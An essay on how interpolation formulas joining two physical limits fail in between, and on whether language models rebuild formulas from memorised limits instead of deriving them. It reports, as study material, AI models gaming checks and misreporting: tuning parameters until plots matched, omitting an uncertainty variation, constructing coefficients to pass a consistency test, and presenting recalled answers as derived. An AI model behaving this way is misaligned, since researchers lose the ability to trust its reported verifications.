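| 10 | 0.0990 | 0.1000 (1% too high) | 0.0990 (no visible error) |

Using K removes most of the error, but the reciprocal sum is still up to 21 percent too high. The error is largest near γ/ω = 0.004, where Δ is only about 0.3, well inside the region where one would expect the weak-friction limit to apply. It comes from the square root in A. Adding reciprocals lowers the weak-friction rate by a fraction Δ, but the correct reduction is 0.82√Δ, which is much larger when Δ is small. At Δ = 0.01, the correct rate is 8 percent below Kramers' limit, while the reciprocal sum is only 1 percent below it.

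The Mel'nikov-Meshkov formula itself joins regimes by assuming that the effects of weak and strong friction can be multiplied. It also assumes that the barrier is much higher than kT. Eli Pollak, Hermann Grabert and Peter Hänggi later gave it a firmer basis by following the unstable motion of the particle and its surroundings together instead of the particle alone. According to *Improvements to Kramers Turnover Theory*, their derivation contains no ansatz, and their theory also covers friction with memory, which depends on how the particle moved earlier. *Quantum Kramers turnover* notes that they no longer needed an ad hoc function in the rate for strong friction. The older formula remains easier to use because its expression for the energy loss is much simpler.

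Independent evidence also supports the turnover. *The Kramers turnover in terms of a macro-state projection on phase space* (2024) reproduced it in simulations at 25 friction values. *Thermal fluctuations of magnetic nanoparticles* (2012) lists successful tests of the Mel'nikov-Meshkov formula, including one on rotating molecules. It also warns that the separate friction regimes are artifacts of the methods used to calculate the limits. The particle doesn't switch from one mechanism to another at some value of γ.

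### The correlation energy of an electron gas

One of the limits was missing for the electron gas, a simple model of a metal in which electrons move through a uniform background of positive charge. Its dimensionless parameter, r_s, is the radius of a sphere that contains one electron on average, divided by the Bohr radius (the size of a hydrogen atom). A small r_s means a dense gas, and ordinary metals have values between about 2 and 6.

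Electrons repel each other, so they keep apart, which lowers their energy. The standard first approximation, Hartree-Fock, leaves out most of this avoidance. The correlation energy, ε, is the true energy minus the Hartree-Fock energy, and it is always negative.

At very low density, the electrons have so little kinetic energy that they settle into a crystal. *Density Functional Theory of Material Design* (2023) calculates the energy in this limit by surrounding each electron with a sphere of positive charge that neutralizes it, so that the spheres don't interact. In hartrees (1 hartree is 27.2 electronvolts), the attraction between the electron and its sphere contributes −1.5/r_s, and the sphere's self-repulsion contributes 0.6/r_s, for a total of −0.9/r_s. Hartree-Fock already accounts for −0.46/r_s, which leaves a correlation energy of −0.44/r_s.

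Eugene Wigner predicted this crystal in 1934. *Random-phase approximation and its applications in computational chemistry and materials science* (2012) reports that he first gave estimates only for low and high densities and interpolated between them later. His formula, which *Non-universality of commonly used correlation-energy density functionals* dates to four years after the first paper, is

ε = −0.44/(r_s + 7.8).

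Wigner's formula for the correlation energy has the correct leading term at low density. At high density it approaches a constant, −0.056 hartree, but this value was never derived as a limit. In *Emergent Behavior in Strongly Correlated Electron Systems* (Pines, 2016), David Pines, who worked on the problem from 1948, traces the constant to an approximate calculation that Wigner expected to hold at about ten times the density of metals. Pines calls the result a "bold interpolation".

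The correct high-density energy doesn't go to a constant. The simplest calculation of it gives infinity, because the electric force has such a long range that distant electrons contribute too much. In reality, the other electrons screen the force at long distances. Screening makes the result finite but leaves a logarithm. Gell-Mann and Brueckner (1957), in *Correlation Energy of an Electron Gas at High Density*, summed the terms responsible and found, converted to hartrees,

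ε = 0.0311 ln r_s − 0.048 + terms that vanish as r_s goes to 0.

They credit Wilhelm Macke (1950) and Pines (1953) with calculations that lead to essentially the same logarithm, and note that its coefficient could also be deduced from Wigner's earlier work. They contributed the first exact formula for the constant. So the ingredients for the logarithm existed when Wigner published his interpolation, but he did not have the high-density limit in this form. At r_s = 0.01, his formula gives less than a third of the correct energy.

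Between the limits, we can compare the formula with quantum Monte Carlo, which computes the energy by random sampling. The Monte Carlo values below come from *Correlation energy of the paramagnetic electron gas at the thermodynamic limit* (Azadi, Drummond and Vinko, 2022). The last column is an interpolation that Jianwei Sun, John Perdew and Michael Seidl published in 2010.

| r_s | Monte Carlo (eV per electron) | Wigner | Sun, Perdew and Seidl |
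|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −2.124 | −1.443 (32% too small) | −2.108 (0.8% too small) |
| 1 | −1.643 | −1.361 (17% too small) | −1.637 (0.4% too small) |
| 2 | −1.231 | −1.222 (0.8% too small) | −1.215 (1.3% too small) |
| 5 | −0.776 | −0.935 (20% too large) | −0.755 (2.8% too small) |
| 10 | −0.511 | −0.673 (32% too large) | −0.495 (3.0% too small) |
| 20 | −0.316 | −0.431 (36% too large) | −0.308 (2.5% too small) |

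Wigner's formula crosses the correct curve near r_s = 2, so a test only there would have shown almost no error. At r_s = 4, roughly the value for sodium, it is 16 percent too large. Pines nevertheless calls it remarkably successful for the cohesive energy of the alkali metals, the energy that holds their atoms together. Correlation is only one contribution to the cohesive energy, so matching that energy is a weak test of ε.

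The errors at large r_s are more surprising, because Wigner's formula has the correct limit there. The true correlation energy approaches that limit extremely slowly. *Energy, Specific Heat, and Magnetic Properties of the Low-Density Electron Gas* (1961) calculated the next term, which comes from the vibrations of the electron crystal. This term reduces the correlation energy by a fraction of about 3/√r_s, which is still 10 percent at r_s = 900. The corresponding correction in Wigner's formula is 7.8/r_s, which is less than 1 percent there.

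Sun, Perdew and Seidl had far more information than Wigner. They set their formula's seven parameters using four conditions at high density and three at low density. Loos and Gill (2011), in *Correlation energy of the spin-polarized uniform electron gas at high density*, describe the formula as a Padé-like approximant built on exact or nearly exact coefficients, with no fit to Monte Carlo data. Most of these coefficients were unavailable to Wigner. Among the terms beyond Gell-Mann and Brueckner's, the coefficient of r_s ln r_s was not known until 1964, and a part needed for the coefficient of r_s was not known until 1999, according to *High-density correlation energy of the electron gas* (2026).

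The form of the later interpolation matters as much as the number of conditions. Like the true energy, it contains logarithms at the high-density end and half-integer powers of r_s at the low-density end. The abstract of a talk on this approach, *Correlation Energy of 3D Spin-Polarized Electron Gas*, says the two limits contain "almost enough information" to determine the energy over the full range, and the table supports this for an electron gas without spin polarization.

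The interpolation helped to find an error in a simulation. In 2013, a Monte Carlo calculation by Spink and colleagues gave a correlation energy of −1.996 eV at r_s = 0.5, about 5 percent smaller in magnitude than the interpolation. In *How accurate are the parametrized correlation energies of the uniform electron gas?* (2018), Bhattarai, Patra and colleagues noticed that the simulated energies moved away from the known high-density expansion as r_s decreased, and suggested that the simulation was at fault. In 2022, Azadi and colleagues improved the simulation and got −2.124 eV. Calculations of this type are expected to overestimate the total energy, so the lower value is very likely more accurate.

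Bhattarai and colleagues also corrected the interpolation. For a gas in which all the spins point the same way, Sun, Perdew and Seidl had used 0.003125 for the coefficient of r_s ln r_s, but the exact value is 0.004792. The original number came from taking two limits in the wrong order. Correcting it changed the energy at r_s = 0.5 by only 0.010 eV, or about 1 percent. A subleading coefficient can thus be wrong by a third with little effect on values between the limits, provided that the other conditions constrain the formula.

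### A force that changes sign twice

A formula for the critical Casimir force can get even the sign of the force wrong. This force arises when a mixture of two liquids is confined between two parallel plates, close to the temperature at which the liquids separate. Near this critical point, the composition of the mixture fluctuates over long distances. The plates restrict these fluctuations, which produces a force between the plates. The force pulls the plates together if both strongly attract the same liquid, and pushes them apart if they strongly attract different liquids.

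Mohry, Maciołek and Dietrich (2010), in *Crossover of Critical Casimir forces between different surface universality classes*, calculated what happens when the attraction to the plates isn't strong. For many surfaces, they could get the answer from the strong-attraction limit. The composition between two weaker plates is the same as in a slice of a thicker film between two strong ones, so it's enough to stretch the known solution. If r is the stretching factor and y measures the distance from the critical temperature in scaled units, the force is

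force(y) = r⁴ × strong-limit force(y/r²).

The factor r depends on the plates and the temperature, but r⁴ is always positive. Stretching can therefore weaken the force or move its peak, but it can't turn attraction into repulsion.

Rescaling the limiting formula works except in a narrow crossover regime, where one plate strongly attracts one liquid and the second plate only weakly attracts the other. In that regime, the force has more than one maximum or minimum as the temperature changes, and for some surfaces it changes sign twice. A rescaled limit would have the wrong sign over part of this range, so its error would exceed 100 percent. Mohry and colleagues used mean-field theory, which neglects some of the fluctuations, so their numbers are approximate, but simulations of a three-dimensional film of tiny magnets show similar trends.

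### Corrections that already pointed to the error

These formulas fail for different physical reasons, but the four that join two limits all get the first correction to a limit wrong. The table lists that correction for one limit of each formula. In the row for pipes, roughness is the height of the bumps divided by the viscous length.

| Quantity | End of the range | First correction in the joined formula | Correct first correction |
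|---|---|---|---|
| Gas flow through a tube | Viscous | Adds 1 | Adds about 0.59 |
| Pipe friction | Smooth | Grows in proportion to roughness | None for uniform sand up to a roughness of 3.5 |
| Escape rate, joined with K | Weak friction | Lowers the rate by a fraction Δ | Lowers it by a fraction 0.82√Δ |
| Correlation energy | Low density | Lowers its size by a fraction 7.8/r_s | Lowers it by a fraction 3/√r_s |

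For the escape rate and the correlation energy, the correct correction contains a square root, but the interpolation formula gives an integer power. Adjusting the coefficients can't fix this, because a reciprocal sum never produces √Δ. A physicist who found the square root would therefore know that the formula had an unsuitable form.

The corrections can also reveal a feature that the limits don't show. In the tube, near the collisionless limit, occasional collisions interrupt the molecules' long flights, so the flow drops below its collisionless value of 1. In the viscous limit it is far above 1. Because the flow varies continuously between the limits, it must have a minimum. We can infer this from the sign of the first correction, without knowing its size or measuring the flow at Kn = 1.

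## Do language models derive formulas or rebuild them from memory?

The failed formulas for pipes and metals joined the two ends of a range with a simple expression. A language model asked for a derivation could build a formula the same way, since it may have memorized the famous limits of a textbook problem without being able to solve the problem.

### The reconstruction hypothesis

According to this hypothesis, a model sometimes produces a formula in four steps:

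1. It recalls how the quantity behaves in each well-known limit.
2. It assembles the simplest expression that behaves correctly in all of them.
3. It checks the limits, and the expression passes because the model built it from them.
4. It presents the expression as the result of a derivation.

Suppose someone asks a model how fast a particle escapes over a barrier, for any strength of friction. The model recalls Kramers' rates for weak and strong friction and adds their reciprocals, on the grounds that two waiting times add up. This reads like a derivation, and the result is right in both limits. In between, the rate can be almost five times too high.

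No experiment found so far isolates this process, so it remains a hypothesis. It does make predictions that differ from what we would expect if a model derived the formula and made a slip along the way:

| Feature of the wrong answer | Model rebuilt it from the limits | Model derived it but slipped |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Simple, often a sum or a sum of reciprocals | About as complicated as the correct formula |
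| Leading terms in well-known limits | Correct | Often wrong |
| Subleading coefficients | Wrong, except by luck | Right or wrong, depending on the slip |
| Written working | Does not support the answer | Leads to the answer through a mistake that a reader can find |

An ordinary slip by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra illustrates the difference. In one problem from QFT-Bench, the set of 75 quantum field theory problems in *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain*, the model had to find how strongly a massive force-carrying particle interacts with itself when the Higgs particle is too heavy to appear directly. It used the right method but overlooked a normalization factor, which doubled the square of the Higgs mass. This made its answer too large by a factor of √2 for all values of the masses, so checking any limit where the answer is known would reveal the mistake.

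### How much can models recall?

Models can often recall a formula before they see any data. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 14 models with 118 problems from current research in six disciplines. The researchers gave each model the quantity to predict and the names, units, descriptions and typical ranges of the inputs, but no measurements. Each model tried five times to write down the standard formula. The formula counted as recalled if at least three attempts had the same variables, exponents and number of terms as the best published formula, even if the coefficients differed.

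The models recalled the formula in 31.7 percent of the 1,652 model-problem pairs, with rates ranging from 15.3 percent for GPT-4o mini to 44.1 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. All 14 models recalled the same 11 formulas, and no model recalled any of another 46. Ten models, five of them from the main group, also took the same test on a collection of textbook physics formulas. They recalled 58.8 percent of those, compared with 28.3 percent of the research formulas.

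Some of these matches may not come from memory, since a model could work out the form of a simple law from the units and a little physics. The test also ignores coefficients, so it doesn't measure whether models remember subleading terms correctly.

For each problem, Huang and colleagues then built a simulator that follows a published formula with a change in its structure, such as an extra term. A language model starts without data, chooses the inputs for simulated experiments, and proposes a formula based on the results. For the 11 formulas that every model had recalled, models recovered at least the published form 92 percent of the time. For the 46 that no model had recalled, this fell to 61 percent. But the models found the complete altered law only 12 to 13 percent of the time, whether or not they had recalled the original.

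One problem used the Beer-Lambert law, in which the absorbance of a solution is proportional to its concentration and to the distance light travels through it. All 14 models recovered the published form, and none found the complete altered law. We would expect this if the models relied on a familiar formula and missed the new part.

Familiar formulas aren't the only explanation, however. An added term can be small compared with the rest of the formula and hard to find in noisy data. If familiar formulas had kept the models from finding the new terms, complete recovery should have been lower for the formulas they recalled, and it wasn't. The best model, GPT-6, also did far better than the average, finding the complete altered law in 42 percent of all problems and in 39 percent of those whose original formula no model had recalled.

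Models can also assemble a plausible expression, as the second step of the hypothesis requires. In another of these problems, they had to describe how the proton's electric form factor changes with the momentum transferred in a collision. GPT-5.4 mini fitted several simple expressions to 37 measurements. The expressions fitted about equally well, but at a momentum transfer about three times the largest measured, their values ranged from 0.088 to 1.02. The model submitted one that has the correct value at zero momentum transfer and falls off smoothly.

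That formula met every scientific requirement listed for this problem, but its error on new measurements was about 13 percent larger than that of the best published formula. Seven other models also met every requirement, with errors at least twice as large as the published formula's. The task was to fit data, not to derive a formula, and the new measurements lay beyond the old ones instead of between two known limits. Still, half of the models wrote a formula that behaved sensibly where the requirements tested it and was badly wrong elsewhere.

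### Familiar results that override the problem

Recall would do little harm if models always dropped familiar results that did not fit the problem. The strongest models usually get the problem right. On QFT-Bench, 12 of the 39 models scored above 95 percent, and GPT-6.1 Sol solved all 75 problems. The weakest two scored 41.3 percent.

A judge model, Claude Opus 5, sorted the wrong answers into four groups. In one group, "strong-prior errors", a familiar textbook result overrides the information in the problem or the model's own derivation. These errors made up 23.4 percent of failures in the higher-scoring half of the models and 13.4 percent in the lower-scoring half. The higher-scoring models still make fewer of them in total because they fail much less often. But strong-prior errors seem to decline more slowly as models improve than conceptual errors, which made up 23.4 percent of failures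 in the higher-scoring half and 47.2 percent in the lower-scoring half.

Moonshot AI's model Kimi K3 made one of these errors after it had already derived the correct answer. The problem defines a symmetry transformation and asks for the conserved charge that belongs to it, in terms of an electric part Q and a magnetic part g. The model found

Q/e + θeg/8π²

where e is the strength of the coupling and θ is another constant of the theory. This is correct. It then multiplied the result by e, so that the electric part became the conventional electric charge, and reported Q + θe²g/8π². But the problem had already fixed the normalization, so the answer was wrong.

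This is clear evidence that a familiar formula can replace a derived one. But it isn't a limit-matching error, because the answer is wrong by a factor of e everywhere, including at θ = 0, where it should be Q/e. A limit check would catch the mistake if it used the problem's convention instead of the textbook one.

In *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds*, Zhang (2026) looked for the same effect by inventing worlds where familiar physics is wrong. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro read everyday descriptions of what happens in each world, then had to work out the rules, restate them precisely, use them to make predictions, and review their own work. Each model did this five times per world.

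In one world, force determines a body's speed rather than its acceleration. Gemini brought back Newton's law, F = ma, in four of its five trials. But none of the three models' 45 numerical predictions for this world combined the right direction of change with an amount taken from Newton's law.

The models did worse in Decay World, where every measurable quantity loses 1 percent of its value per second. Of 60 numerical predictions, 37 were correct, and the other 23 had the right direction of change but the wrong amount. The most common mistake was to assume that energy loses 1 percent per second and to calculate the measured quantity from that, although the descriptions did not mention energy.

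For a weight on a spring, energy is proportional to the square of the amplitude, so on this assumption the amplitude would lose only about 0.5 percent per second. The fraction left after t seconds would be 0.995^t instead of 0.99^t. Both formulas start at 1 and approach zero. The error is largest after about 138 seconds, when 0.995^t gives half the starting amplitude instead of a quarter. Checking only that the motion starts at full size and dies out would not distinguish the formulas, but comparing their leading terms at late times would. In one of the descriptions, an amplitude of 10 cm falls to 3.7 cm in 100 seconds, which contradicts the energy assumption, since that would give about 6 cm.

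In each of Zhang's three worlds, at least two thirds of the models' self-reviews that should have reported an earlier error said there was none. Each world had only 15 trials, and the situation is unusual, since in real physics a model would be right to think about energy. The study therefore shows that models can wrongly bring familiar relations into a calculation, but not how often they do so in ordinary problems.

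### Working that does not support the answer

In the last step of the hypothesis, the model presents a formula as derived when it wasn't. The nearest evidence comes from QFT-Bench, where Claude Opus 5 also judged whether the written working for each correct answer justified it. Averaged over the 39 models, 7.2 percent of correct answers had working that did not. The rate was roughly 20 to 40 percent for Meta's Llama models and close to zero for several of the strongest models.

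Claude Opus 4.6 gave one of these answers when it had to derive a central charge, a number that characterizes certain two-dimensional quantum theories. In this problem, it depends on a parameter λ, and the correct result is

c = 1 − 3(2λ − 1)² = −12λ² + 12λ − 2.

The model's working gave c/2 = λ² + (λ − 1)² − 2λ(λ − 1). The right-hand side equals (λ − (λ − 1))², which is always 1, so the central charge would be 2 for every λ. On the next line, the model wrote the correct formula, introducing it with "After careful sign tracking (which many references confirm)". Changing signs could not have fixed the working, because its three terms give at most 4λ² whatever their signs, and the correct expression for c/2 contains 6λ².

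The formula evidently did not come from the displayed calculation, and the mention of references suggests that the model recalled it. The model recalled it correctly, but if it had recalled a slightly wrong formula, the calculation would not have revealed the error.

Llama 4 Maverick did something similar in a longer calculation. While finding the determinant of a two-by-two matrix, it calculated one entry as 28h² + 8h. It then wrote the correct value, 8h² + 4h, in the matrix without explaining the change, and got the right determinant.

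The average of 7.2 percent is uncertain because, in a sample of 60 responses, the judge agreed with human experts about the working only 73 percent of the time. It disagreed with them several times more often than it found unsupported answers. Large differences, such as the one between the Llama models and the strongest models, are more trustworthy than the average.

The figure also doesn't measure recall. It includes answers in which two mistakes cancelled, and it leaves out those with too little working to judge, where a model may well have recalled the formula. Most importantly, it covers only correct answers. A formula that a model rebuilt from the limits would usually be wrong in between, so it would count as a failure. Some such formulas could be among the conceptual errors, which include results that a model asserted without a real calculation, but the benchmark doesn't count these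 separately.

### The case for recall

Recalling a formula is often appropriate. People usually apply Newton's laws without deriving them first, and a model that remembers the correct law can calculate with it. Jang, Park and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of recall in *In-Context Examples Suppress Scientific Knowledge Recall in LLMs*, using 60 tasks from five subjects. In a typical task, the model gets a few temperature readings from a cooling object, must infer the cooling rate and the temperature of the surroundings, and then predicts when the object will reach a given temperature.

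When GPT-5.2 received only the task, it recalled a known law and calculated with it in its written working in 86 to 100 percent of trials, depending on the subject. Adding ten examples with inputs and answers reduced this share by 6 to 20 percentage points, because the model more often fitted a pattern to the examples. In economics, accuracy fell from 88.3 to 72.7 percent when the examples were added. With examples present, answers based on recalled laws were correct 78.2 percent of the time, compared with 50.9 percent for answers that mixed a law with pattern fitting.

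In one of the mixed answers, the model switched from derivation to interpolation partway through. The task was to find how much buyers gain in a market with two competing firms. The model correctly derived the quantity sold, but then estimated the gain by drawing a straight line between the two nearest examples. It got 1,544.8 instead of 1,481.5, about 4 percent too high. The model showed this step in its answer, so a reader could see where the derivation stopped.

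Fitting patterns can also raise the score. In geoscience, accuracy rose from 55.3 to 68.7 percent when the model saw examples, but 32 percent of its correct answers with examples had no correct derivation. The model often remembered the right law but applied it with the wrong convention, an error the examples helped it avoid. Jang and colleagues did not test whether the model remembers two limits and guesses what lies between them, which is different from using a complete law from memory.

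Building a formula from its limits is legitimate if the author discloses it. Planck's radiation law began this way, and measurements then had to confirm it. A reader who thinks a formula was derived has less reason to ask for such a test.

Written working also doesn't necessarily show how a model found its answer. A model may calculate something without writing it down, or write it in a thinking mode that the reader doesn't see. Claude Opus 4.6 could have worked out the central charge correctly and then displayed a faulty version of the calculation. A model could also recall an answer and then write a flawless derivation of it. QFT-Bench addresses only whether the written working supports the answer.

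The best argument that the problem may shrink is that, within a family of models, the share of correct answers that have sound working rises roughly in line with accuracy. But the strongest models can solve nearly every problem on this benchmark, so they rarely have to answer without a complete derivation. Their working could be less reliable in a long research calculation, such as the one Schwartz supervised, where they may not be able to finish every step.

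### An experiment that would decide

Researchers could test whether models rebuild formulas from their limits by altering a problem so that the correct formula changes in the intermediate regime but keeps the same leading terms at both ends. A model that derives its answer should give the new formula, while one that relies on the limits should give the old formula, which would still pass the model's limit checks.

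Huang and colleagues use altered laws that come close to this, but they chose the alterations to be plausible, simple and consistent with the original problem, not to leave the limits unchanged.

Planck's oscillator shows how such an alteration could work. Suppose that the oscillator can hold any number of quanta except two. The derivation is the same as before, except that the term for two quanta drops out of both sums. The average number of quanta is then

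n(x) = [e^(−x)/(1 − e^(−x))² − 2e^(−2x)] / [1/(1 − e^(−x)) − e^(−2x)].

This is still close to 1/x when x is small and to e^(−x) when x is large. But at x = 1 it gives 0.449, while the usual formula, 1/(e^x − 1), gives 0.582, which is 30 percent too high. The first correction at small x also changes from −1/2 to +1/2.

A model that answers with the usual formula might have overlooked the new condition, so the experiment needs a control, such as forbidding one quantum instead of two. The algebra is just as hard, but the average at large x becomes 2e^(−2x), so the usual formula fails in that limit. If a model gives the usual formula about equally often in both versions, it is probably overlooking the condition. If it does so much more often when two quanta are forbidden, it is probably accepting a familiar formula because the limits are right.

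Current models would probably solve both versions, because the sums are short. A useful experiment would need many such pairs with longer derivations, so that even strong models fail on some. It should also compare prompts that state the limits with prompts that don't. If stating the limits makes models produce more formulas that are right at both ends and wrong in between, that would be direct evidence that they build answers from the limits.

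## What did such errors look like in real research calculations?

Records from two research projects in late 2025 and early 2026 show the mistakes a language model made and how physicists found them. In one project, the model took part of a formula from a different physical system. In the other, it applied equations to any number of particles after deriving them only for two. Some of the mistakes were limit-matching errors or close to them, and others were false reports of the checks that should have exposed the mistakes.

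### A step in the shape of collisions

In the first project, Schwartz supervised Claude Opus 4.5 as it worked on a calculation during the last two weeks of December 2025. He chose a problem he was confident he could solve himself. His rules allowed him to give the model only written instructions, so he could not edit its files or paste in his own calculations, though he could pass on calculations by GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0.

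When an electron and a positron annihilate, they can produce a quark and an antiquark, which may emit gluons. Each of these particles turns into a spray of particles called a jet. The C-parameter describes the shape of the whole event. It is 0 if everything flies out along one line and 1 if the particles spread evenly in all directions. If they all lie in one plane, C can't exceed 3/4. Three particles always lie in a plane because their momenta add up to zero, and they reach 3/4 only when they have equal energies and fly out 120° apart. C can exceed 3/4 only if there is a fourth particle and some momentum points out of the plane.

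The simplest calculation, with three particles, therefore gives a distribution of C that drops from a finite height to zero at 3/4. Physicists call this place the Sudakov shoulder. The next order of the calculation adds a fourth particle, but its prediction grows without bound just above the shoulder. In terms of the dimensionless parameter c = (8/3)(C − 3/4), its largest terms are proportional to

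5.67 ln²c + 7.83 ln c

if we count five kinds of quark. To get a finite answer, physicists add up the largest logarithms from every order, which they call resummation. The correct formula, which Schwartz (2026), in *Resummation of the C-Parameter Sudakov Shoulder Using Effective Field Theory*, gives for C above 3/4, is

(α_s/2π)·A·[1 − R(c)] + remainder

where α_s is the strength of the strong force (about 0.118 here) and (α_s/2π)·A is the height of the step. R goes to zero at the shoulder, so the first term joins up with the value just below it. The remainder contains whatever the second-order calculation has besides the large logarithms.

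### Jet functions from another system

A factorisation formula builds R from a hard function for the original three particles, a jet function for the particles inside each jet, and a soft function for low-energy gluons between the jets. Everything else in the paper depends on this formula, and it was wrong in the model's revised draft. The model had copied something from a different physical system without adapting it. Schwartz writes that the formula looked natural and that he didn't spot the problem right away. He needed hours to confirm where the fault was. He then told the model that its collinear sector (the part for the jets) was wrong and that it had to derive a new jet function from first principles, which it did.

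He doesn't name the other system. A likely candidate is heavy jet mass, another measure of an event's shape, because its factorisation formula has the same structure and the model had started by reviewing a paper on it. There, the jet function depends only on the mass m of the jet. For the C-parameter, a particle that splits in two inside a jet contributes

c = 12 sin²φ · m²/Q²

where Q is the total energy and φ is the angle between the plane of the splitting and the plane of the event.

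If the model used the standard jet functions unchanged and got everything else right, the coefficient of ln²c would still be 5.67, but the coefficient of ln c would be −4.62 instead of 7.83. The two logarithmic terms would add up to 74 instead of 33 at c = 0.04, and their sum would still be 18 percent too high at c = 10⁻⁶. This would be a limit-matching error with a wrong subleading coefficient, and it would fade extremely slowly towards the shoulder.

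The well-known limit here is c going to zero, but checking the limit where the angle φ goes to zero would have exposed the error quickly. At φ = 0, a particle splits within the plane of the event, so everything still lies in one plane, C can't rise above 3/4, and the contribution to c has to be zero. The correct formula gives zero in this case, while the standard jet function counts this splitting like any other.

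The same case shows another mistake in the draft. The model had written, without a derivation, that a soft gluon of energy ω raises C in proportion to ω/Q. The other three particles must give up this energy, which lowers C by 3ω/2Q. The gluon itself contributes (3ω/2Q)(1 + sin²ψ), where ψ is its angle out of the plane, so the total change is (3ω/2Q) sin²ψ, which is zero for a gluon in the plane. The model found the dependence on direction when Schwartz told it to start from scratch.

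Each part of such a formula depends on an arbitrary energy scale, and another standard check is whether this dependence cancels when the parts are combined. It would not cancel with the standard jet functions. Schwartz had to tell the model which checks to make, but it then did each in about five minutes, and each revealed some bugs. He doesn't report which check found which bug.

A check of this kind can't validate coefficients that were chosen to satisfy it, because they will pass whether or not the calculation behind them is right. When Schwartz asked the model to verify that its formulas gave the right second-order terms, it kept producing documents with coefficients that weren't in the paper. The justification in one document was that the coefficients had been constructed to satisfy the consistency condition.

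### The Sudakov shortcut

While writing the computer code, the model replaced the resummed formula with a simpler one based on other examples:

NLL = Singular × Sudakov

NLL stands for next-to-leading logarithm, the accuracy of the resummation. "Singular" refers to the logarithmic terms of the second-order calculation, and the Sudakov factor is the suppression that comes from adding up all orders. To test a resummed formula, physicists can set its energy scales equal, which switches the resummation off, and check that the singular terms come back. The shortcut always passes because it multiplies the singular terms by the Sudakov factor, which is then 1. The test is informative for the correct formula, because 1 − R has to reproduce the singular terms without containing them as a factor.

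We can roughly estimate the error by keeping only the largest logarithm at each order and holding α_s fixed. Then R = exp(−y), where y = 0.106 ln²c. In units of the step height, the correct formula without the remainder is 1 − exp(−y), and the shortcut is y·exp(−y).

| c | C | Correct form | Shortcut | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.863 | 0.143 | 0.132 | 8% too low |
| 0.1 | 0.788 | 0.431 | 0.321 | 26% too low |
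| 0.04 | 0.765 | 0.668 | 0.366 | 45% too low |
| 0.01 | 0.754 | 0.895 | 0.236 | 74% too low |
| 0.001 | 0.750 | 0.994 | 0.032 | 97% too low |

The two forms agree when the logarithm is small. Near the shoulder, the correct one approaches 1 and the shortcut approaches 0, so a check there would have caught the mistake. According to Schwartz, it took hours of debugging before the model wrote that its formula passed trivially and had the wrong physics.

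### Plots that agreed too well

The final formula itself contains an interpolation. R depends on three energy scales, which should be Q, Q√c and Qc near the shoulder and all equal to Q far above it. Schwartz moved between these choices with a smooth switching function centred at c = 0.08. He varied the function's centre between 0.03 and 0.13, along with its width and the scales themselves, and used the spread of the results as the uncertainty, which is about 15 to 20 percent for C between 0.75 and 0.85.

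For an earlier draft, the model had been told to make an uncertainty band in this standard way. It left out the hard-scale variation on the grounds that it changed the result too much, then smoothed the curve, and the plot looked excellent. Schwartz also found that the model had been changing parameters until its plots matched, instead of looking for the errors that caused the mismatch. When he questioned a term containing ln 3, it replied that it had only been masking the problem.

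These errors can hide limit-matching errors, though they are a different kind of mistake. The paper compares its formula with a simulation by subtracting the predicted logarithms from the simulated distribution. The remainder should level off as c goes to zero. If the coefficient of ln c were wrong, the remainder would keep growing, so this test can catch a mistake that a comparison of leading terms misses. It can't catch the mistake if someone has tuned the coefficient to fit the simulation. The final plot doesn't help much either, since the corrected version looks similar to the one the model had altered.

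Schwartz also had GPT and Gemini check detailed versions of Claude's calculations. The models caught each other's mistakes, and GPT solved the hardest integral, but he found a few places where all three had missed terms. None of them seemed able to apply MS-bar, a standard convention for removing infinities, and they left in a stray log(4π). If such a term remains in only one part of the formula, it acts like a change of energy scale, which alters the smaller logarithmic terms but not the coefficient of the largest. Agreement between the models is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between three independent calculations, possibly because the models were trained on many of the same texts.

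### From two particles to many

The second project's test didn't depend on anyone's judgment of a plot. In *Bethe Ansatz with a Large Language Model*, Pozsgay and Vona (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.2 Pro and 5.4 Pro to find the energies of three spin chains with no published solution of this kind. A spin chain is a row of tiny magnets that each point up or down, here closed into a ring. If most point up, each one that points down behaves like a particle moving around the ring.

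In 1931, Hans Bethe proposed an ansatz for such systems. Each particle has a momentum p, and whenever two particles change places, the wave function is multiplied by a factor S. Taking particle j once around a ring of L magnets, past all the others, must give back the same wave function, so

e^(ip_j L) = the product of S(p_k, p_j) over all other particles k.

Solving these equations gives the momenta, and adding up the particles' separate energies gives the total energy. Only S describes how the particles affect one another, and it comes from the two-particle problem.

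In some runs, the model solved the two-particle problem and then used these equations for any number of particles without checking all the conditions this requires. The extension is safe for the first chain, where S is a number. In the other two chains, a lone particle hops two sites at a time, so it stays on either the odd or the even sites, and this gives it a label. When particles with different labels meet, the labels can end up in either order, so S has to be a matrix.

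The order of three particles can be reversed by starting with either the first pair or the last pair. Both routes give the same result if S is a number, but if S is a matrix the results generally differ unless it satisfies a further condition, the Yang-Baxter equation. This condition does not arise in the two-particle problem, because two particles can change places in only one way. The labels also need their own set of equations, which the nested Bethe ansatz includes.

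Pozsgay and Vona tested the results by exact diagonalization, which means writing the energy of a short chain as a matrix that covers every arrangement of the magnets and computing its eigenvalues, without any ansatz. Four particles on 16 sites have only 1,820 arrangements. Wrong Bethe equations almost always give energies that are not among these eigenvalues, so checking a few randomly chosen solutions is usually enough. The energies have to match to several digits, because different states can have nearly the same energy. In the second chain, one state with all four particles on odd sites has an energy of −7.7740, and another with two on odd and two on even sites has −7.7810.

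A numerical check revealed that the extension was faulty. When the physicists showed the model the mismatch, it switched to the nested Bethe ansatz without being told to use that method. For the third chain, it also found that the equations for the labels have an unusually simple structure, which surprised the physicists. The energies they list for all three chains, with up to four particles, agree with exact diagonalization.

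This mistake resembles a limit-matching error because the equations were right in the cases the model had solved. But they don't become right again in any other limit of the particle number, so the mistake is closer to guessing a general formula from a few small cases. Another mistake on Pozsgay and Vona's list, an extra minus sign in the Bethe equations, has an effect that vanishes as the chain gets longer. In the second chain, a single particle with zero momentum has an energy of 0.407. With the extra sign, its smallest possible momentum on a ring of L sites is π/L, which gives an energy of −0.031 for 16 sites but 0.404 for 1,600. A check on very long chains would miss the mistake, but exact diagonalization would catch it, since that method is practical only for short chains, where the error is large.

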